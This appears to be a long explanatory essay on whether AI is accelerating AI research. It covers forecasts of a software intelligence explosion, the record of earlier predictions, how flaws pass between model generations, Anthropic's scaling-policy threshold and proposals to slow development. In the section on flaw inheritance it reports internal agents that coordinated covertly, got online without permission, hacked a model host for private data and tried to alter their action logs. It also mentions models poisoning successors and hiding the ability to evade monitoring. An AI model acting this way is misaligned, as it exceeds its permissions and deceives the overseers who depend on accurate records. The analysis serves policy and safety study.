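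If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for only 44 percent of Anthropic's acceleration, AI alone makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, rather than 1.7 times. The group's model would then give far less reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher within months.

Another important assumption is how quickly AI's research judgement improves. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), a LessWrong post, splits judgement in the group's model into two skills. The first is predicting whether a gain in a small experiment will survive in a large one, and the second is telling whether a better score means a better model in real use. AI can practise the first because each large run shows whether its prediction was right, but real usefulness is harder to measure.

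The AI Futures Project models judgement as improving by three standard deviations for every year of progress at the 2025 pace. A standard deviation measures how widely people's abilities vary, and three separate an average researcher from roughly the best in a thousand. If both skills improve at that rate, ronbodkin's model has AI overtaking top experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027. If the ability to recognise real usefulness improves at a sixth of that rate, or half a standard deviation a year, the date moves back by only 20 months, to February 2029, because the other skill keeps improving and the gains compound. The half-a-standard-deviation rate is an assumption, though, and nobody has measured how fast either skill improves.

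Cotra points out that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. Nobody can yet tell from the data whether it compounds, because a laboratory whose pace has doubled once and will then hold steady looks much the same for a while as one whose pace will soon double again.

### How much progress could fit into one year

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate how far software alone could take AI once AI can do all the research. They think there is about a 60 percent chance that a software-driven explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit in more than ten. A year of progress here means the usual yearly gains from chips and software combined, but in the explosion all the gains would have to come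 from software.

Software would have to improve much faster than usual to compress several years of progress into one. If effective compute grows 12-fold in a normal year, with software supplying a threefold gain, then three years of progress is a 1,728-fold gain. Ten years is a gain of about 62 billion-fold. To supply three years of progress in one year, software would have to improve nearly seven times as fast as usual on average. Ten years of progress in one year would take about 23 times the usual pace.

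Davidson and Houlden identify three things that determine the size of the jump:

- **The initial speed-up.** If full automation immediately makes software progress ten times as fast, three years could fit into one even if progress then slows somewhat.
- **The return to research.** It decides whether progress keeps getting faster or the burst fades.
- **The distance to the limits.** However fast progress becomes, software can't make chips more useful than physics and mathematics allow.

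A burst of this kind would end when diminishing returns overtake the growth in AI research, or when software nears its limits. Progress would then depend mainly on new chips. A shortage of computing power for experiments could end the burst sooner.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a millionfold gain, about five and a half years of progress at the 12-fold rate, might let a laboratory run 1,000 times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. A laboratory that began with 30,000 AI researchers as good as top experts, thinking 30 times as fast as people, would then have 30 million that think 120 times as fast as people and are each far more capable than any human expert.

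Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its exact numbers. Its estimate of the limits is the least reliable part. In a discussion of the work, Davidson said he had asked various people how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain, then had others review the results. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model assumed, and that a wider range would make very large explosions more likely. The limits could also be closer than he thinks, in which case the burst would end early.

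### The sceptics' case and the replies

The strongest argument against a fast loop is that as AI speeds up some of the work, the remaining slow work limits overall speed more. For example, if people must still do 5 percent of the work at the old pace, this hardly matters when the whole process runs twice as fast, but it prevents the process from ever running more than 20 times as fast. People may keep some of the work even if AI could do it better, because a company wants someone to understand the results and take responsibility for them.

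Mowshowitz replies that METR found no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. This is good evidence against a bottleneck at today's speed, but much weaker evidence about a lab moving ten times as fast. Anthropic removed the details on bottlenecks from the public report, so outsiders can't check how much further acceleration METR's finding covers.

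Slow adoption could also delay AI progress. Anthropic says that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election come sooner. An AI company can automate its own research without waiting for hospitals or governments, so these limits are mainly a reason to expect a delay between better AI and its effects elsewhere. But slow adoption might slow that research too. Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin cites, argues that outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If he is right, AI could become superhuman at AI research well before it does at everything else, a longer gap than the AI Futures Project expects.

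Other sceptics object to the idea itself. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in the term refers to. When Claude writes code for Anthropic, what improves could be the model, its successor or the company. He also notes that METR's report came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public. The timing is a fair reason to want more evidence, though it doesn't show that METR's estimate is wrong.

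Forecasters have partly answered the complaint about definitions by asking whether a company would rather keep its best people or its AI. This test is much clearer than a phrase such as "AI that improves itself", but no company is likely to face that choice, so people could still disagree about whether an AI had reached the milestone. Mowshowitz distinguishes between when an AI has some ability, when it first has large physical effects, and when people can no longer change the outcome. These dates could be years apart.

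### How earlier forecasts turned out

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. In May 2026, eight months after his deadline, Claude's share of merged code at Anthropic was a little over 80 percent, though the company's leaders put it at 90 percent or more on a broader count. The forecast was roughly right for Anthropic, but too early, and Amodei had not limited it to Anthropic.

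By September 2026 the Ledger had settled five of the 11 forecasts it tracks. The only one that had come true was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its results are weaker evidence about forecasting in general.

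*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) made a broader comparison of forecasts with 18 months of results and found almost the opposite. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast, if it covers only Anthropic, fits that rule.

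| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
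| AI solves a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Todd did little better, giving a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had assumed a larger gap between problems with known answers and new discoveries. Forecasters did better on the wider economy, where most correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

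In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described an intelligence explosion in 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. According to Todd, the world has since moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as their scenario, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. They forecast annualized revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, but Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Lifland and colleagues now estimate that the speed-up from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

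This record is a good reason not to dismiss short timelines as hype, but it is less useful for choosing between 2027 and 2032. Nearly all the successful forecasts were about test scores and revenue, which forecasters could predict by extending existing trends. Forecasts of what happens when AI replaces the researchers have not yet been tested.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves and then develop into agents, but that most of its political and cultural predictions failed. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, and whether that holds is a political question.

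## What the loop favours and how people try to steer it

AI research agents improve fastest at work they can check quickly and cheaply, so a stronger feedback loop would raise some abilities faster than others. This affects how much the economy would change if AI progress accelerated, and what people would have to monitor to control the acceleration.

### Work that is cheap to check

A laboratory that trains a model by reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can supply one within seconds if the task is to pass software tests or speed up a kernel, the code that runs a calculation on a chip. A proof checker can do the same for mathematics. Fast scoring also helps when agents use the trained model for research. An agent that can time a kernel in one minute can try about 10,000 versions in the week another agent spends on a single experiment. The laboratory can also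 train the next model on the records of those attempts, which makes it even better at writing kernels.

AI research contains a lot of such work. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate this research before most other jobs, because it is mostly digital, has many clear measures of success and offers a large competitive advantage. Companies also have better data on their own work than on anyone else's.

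But some of the research is much harder to score. METR (2026) examined Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. METR relied mainly on the model's performance in a version of the NanoGPT speedrun and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### Narrow and broad acceleration

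Cunningham and colleagues divide an AI system's abilities into narrow ones, which help it improve algorithms, and broad ones, which affect economic output. In their model, only the narrow abilities feed back into research, so the loop can accelerate even if broad abilities hardly improve.

Whether broad abilities also accelerate depends on how much they still gain from better algorithms. Suppose each 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the growth rate of efficiency by 0.2 percent, so the loop sustains its own acceleration, but also makes broad abilities 0.3 percent less responsive to further efficiency gains. Because 0.3 is more than 0.2, broad progress slows while the algorithms improve ever faster. The table uses these invented values and starts with efficiency growing 2 percent a week, or almost threefold a year.

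| Total gain in efficiency | Growth of efficiency per week | Gain in broad ability from 1% more efficiency | Growth of broad ability per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2% | 0.50% | 1.0% |
| 32-fold | 4% | 0.18% | 0.7% |
| 1,000-fold | 8% | 0.06% | 0.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues suggest why this might happen. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. So ordinary scaling might be enough to make AI better than people at improving algorithms, while other practical abilities might need data that laboratories don't have.

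They acknowledge that this clean division is a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably extend to much of mathematics and programming and affect the economy, though very unevenly. Progress could also spill over into work that is harder to check. Programming ability already speeds up AI research and attracts paying customers, and Anthropic's rapid revenue growth suggests that the abilities useful for research and those customers pay for have not diverged so far. The small productivity gains in the wider economy fit a narrow acceleration better than a broad one, but slow adoption could explain them too.

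A narrow acceleration might be safer than a general one. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could surpass people in mathematics or computer security long before it does so in general, which would give society more time to respond. But safety also depends on which abilities arrive first. In computer security, attackers and defenders can both work at the speed of AI. In biology, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

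### How a model's flaws can reach its successors

A laboratory that uses a model to build the next one can pass on the model's flaws along with its skills. The model may write some of the training data, grade the answers its successor learns from, or set the tests its successor has to pass.

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those lists, and it came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread the same way. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so it matters most for a company that repeatedly retrains the same base model.

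A flaw in grading can grow when each model is trained on the previous model's grades. Suppose the first model wrongly favours confident answers in 2 percent of its grades, and each later generation makes this mistake 1.5 times as often as the one before. After five generations the rate is about 15 percent. If outside checks halve the rate after each increase, it falls to about 0.5 percent over the same period. Nobody has measured how such errors grow over many generations of frontier models.

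Outside checks can miss a flaw if a model with the same blind spot writes the successor's tests, so scores can stay high while the flaw spreads. Chan and colleagues also worry that as people do less of the research, they will lose the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. They say that Anthropic's AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

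Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could also deliberately "poison" the development of its successors. They give no example of this, but they describe agents evading control. OpenAI had given about 1,200 internal agents computer-security tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to alter the records of their actions. Developers who rely on such records to check a model, or to train the next one, would therefore need copies that the agents can't change.

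Inheritance can also help. For example, training data from Claude Sonnet 5 raised the score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on a safety audit. A laboratory could get similar benefits with less risk by keeping some tests secret from the models that produce the data and having people or unrelated models grade part of the work.

### What laboratories have and outsiders don't

Laboratories use their newest models before anyone else can. In December 2026, Anthropic published data that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Outsiders who judge the company's progress by its products are therefore likely to underestimate it.

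AI companies can also run the same model with more computing power than the public can. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, puts the difference at something like 10,000-fold. This is a loose figure, but a laboratory that runs thousands of agents on one problem can clearly do things that an ordinary customer can't.

Internal use could also widen the gap between laboratories. Suppose one laboratory is six months ahead of another, and AI doubles the leader's pace but not its rival's. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace, and its lead has grown to 18 months.

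Chan and colleagues fear that large leads would weaken the checks that governments, companies and institutions have on each other. These checks work only while nobody can vastly outthink everyone else. A state might turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that. Within a country, leaders who could automate important state functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

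The gap might not grow this way, because ideas also spread between laboratories. Chan and colleagues accept that this could preserve some checks on power. Because ideas spread, secrecy also has a benefit as well as a drawback, since Anthropic's redactions to METR's report kept evidence from its rivals as well as from the public. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which would let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to competitors, if they kept it confidential.

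### Anthropic's warning threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold for automated research in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which explains how it will manage the risks of its models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two.

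For the second route, Anthropic compares its current pace with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. The route applies once Anthropic expects the doubling, even if it hasn't observed it yet.

The company's position changed quickly in 2026:

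| Date in 2026 | Source | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report | Not reached |
| 2 November | First amendment to Anthropic's prospectus | "May imminently meet" it |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly crossed by mid-July |
| 9 November | Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not reached by this model, though uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the prospectus | Reached |

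Anthropic was already less sure of itself in August than before, SiliconANGLE reported. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says one reason was that the company's best tests had become too easy to distinguish between its newest models. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

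The last two positions in the table are compatible because the system card covers a single model, while the November determination depends on Anthropic's overall pace and the models it expects to build. Cotra had concluded a few days earlier that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, because METR had found that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

Using expectations lets a company act before an acceleration appears in benchmark scores. The scores show it only after researchers have built the faster-improving models, which could be too late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. However, the public can't check the forecasts, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

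A threshold of exactly two is also more precise than the measurements, since METR's data on Anthropic could support a figure above or below it. The exact number would matter less if the company strengthened its precautions gradually as it approached the threshold.

### What happens at the threshold

Anthropic plans several precautions at this point, according to Zinner. It would record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, which it calls "eyes on everything". It would also do ambitious security research and test its models systematically for misalignment, including by examining their internal workings. Its own staff should become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find them.

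None of these measures is a pause. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", so whether it joins a wider slowdown depends partly on what other developers do. This is understandable, because a careful company that stopped alone might only lose its influence over the technology, but no company will stop if each waits for the others.

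In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He expects Anthropic to do mostly what it believes is right at the time, with little in the policy to bind it. He sees some value in the regular risk reports and in the points at which the chief executive, the board and others can veto large advances in capability. The policy's flexibility lets Anthropic respond to new evidence, but also loosen safeguards that become burdensome.

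Outside reviews can put some pressure on a company. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in its May review, but only because other evidence had appeared since, such as its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate because the company had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it, which METR thinks has since happened.

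But the reviewers are not fully independent. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and the three METR reviewers did not change their conclusions. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that will weaken as the models improve.

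### What researchers want companies to publish

Better data would help outsiders judge whether the loop is speeding up. Anthropic has proposed that laboratories publish measurements of how much of their research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. It also plans to give several outside organisations access to its internal data so they can monitor these figures, verify safety practices and report incidents.

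Cunningham and colleagues ask for figures that would show how strong the loop is. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing, how companies divide research spending between people, data, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want separate figures for researchers and engineers, and for junior and senior staff. A company could publish most of this without explaining how its methods work, though a rival might still learn something from its spending.

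A company that publishes figures voluntarily can choose what to measure and stop publishing when the results look bad. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring standard reports to officials and independent auditors. Current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or don't specify what to report. The reports could cover when a company decides to use a model more widely internally, how it supervises AI in important research decisions, and any incidents. Keeping the reports confidential would reduce the risk of helping competitors.

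More data won't end every disagreement, since even METR remained uncertain how to interpret what it saw at Anthropic. Standard definitions might help more, because "the share of research done by AI" could mean a share of code, hours, decisions or discoveries.

### Calls to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly, so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He still expects progress to "seem fast". One of his reasons for slowing down was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. Brinsa adds that Amodei saw AI increasingly building the next generation of AI. The leaders of some other large AI companies soon joined the call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*).

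Amodei acknowledges that delay has costs. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He also fears that if careful developers hold back, authoritarian governments could end up in control of the technology. A slowdown therefore makes most sense if it covers all the leading developers and they use the extra time to make AI safer. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), discusses principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily.

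Anthropic has shown little public sign of slowing down so far. Two of its three unreleased models date from around the time of his first essay or later, and the newest is a large improvement. This doesn't prove that the company has ignored his advice, because it might have gone faster otherwise. Without an agreed measure of the pace, nobody can tell whether a company is keeping such a promise.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. Each laboratory would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

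Kaplan welcomed the idea, since he thinks people must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. But he sees three problems with using loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, sets out:

- **Loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning.** Models that predict text equally well can differ widely in ability.
- **A laboratory can change the number without changing much else.** It depends partly on how the laboratory organises training and formats the test.
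- **A limit could push development in a worse direction.** Laboratories would shift their effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

The third problem is that a limit on loss alone could strengthen the narrow abilities that speed up AI research, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks that are easy to check. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would be harder to exploit, but companies would have to agree on more definitions, and a model with information about the tests might hide its ability to evade monitoring.

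### Limits on research compute

A government could instead limit the computing power that companies use for research. Tadepalli favours such rules because he thinks extra computing power explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. The effect of a limit would depend on how well labour can replace experiments. In the formula he borrowed from Greenblatt, halving research compute slows software progress by about 27 percent, but doubling the amount of human and AI labour makes up for the loss. If researchers need near-frontier experiments, the same limit would slow progress much more.

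The limit would also weaken over time as AI learned to get more from each experiment. Regulators could lower it every year, but they would need good data on how quickly experiments were becoming more efficient.

Enforcement would be difficult because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. Inspectors would need to see what each company's chips were doing and decide whether running an AI agent that writes code for both products and experiments counts as research. A company could also move its experiments to a country without a limit.

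A limit on the size of individual training runs would be easier to check, since a large run occupies many chips for weeks. But it would not restrict most experiments, and it would have to be quite low to affect frontier models. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026.
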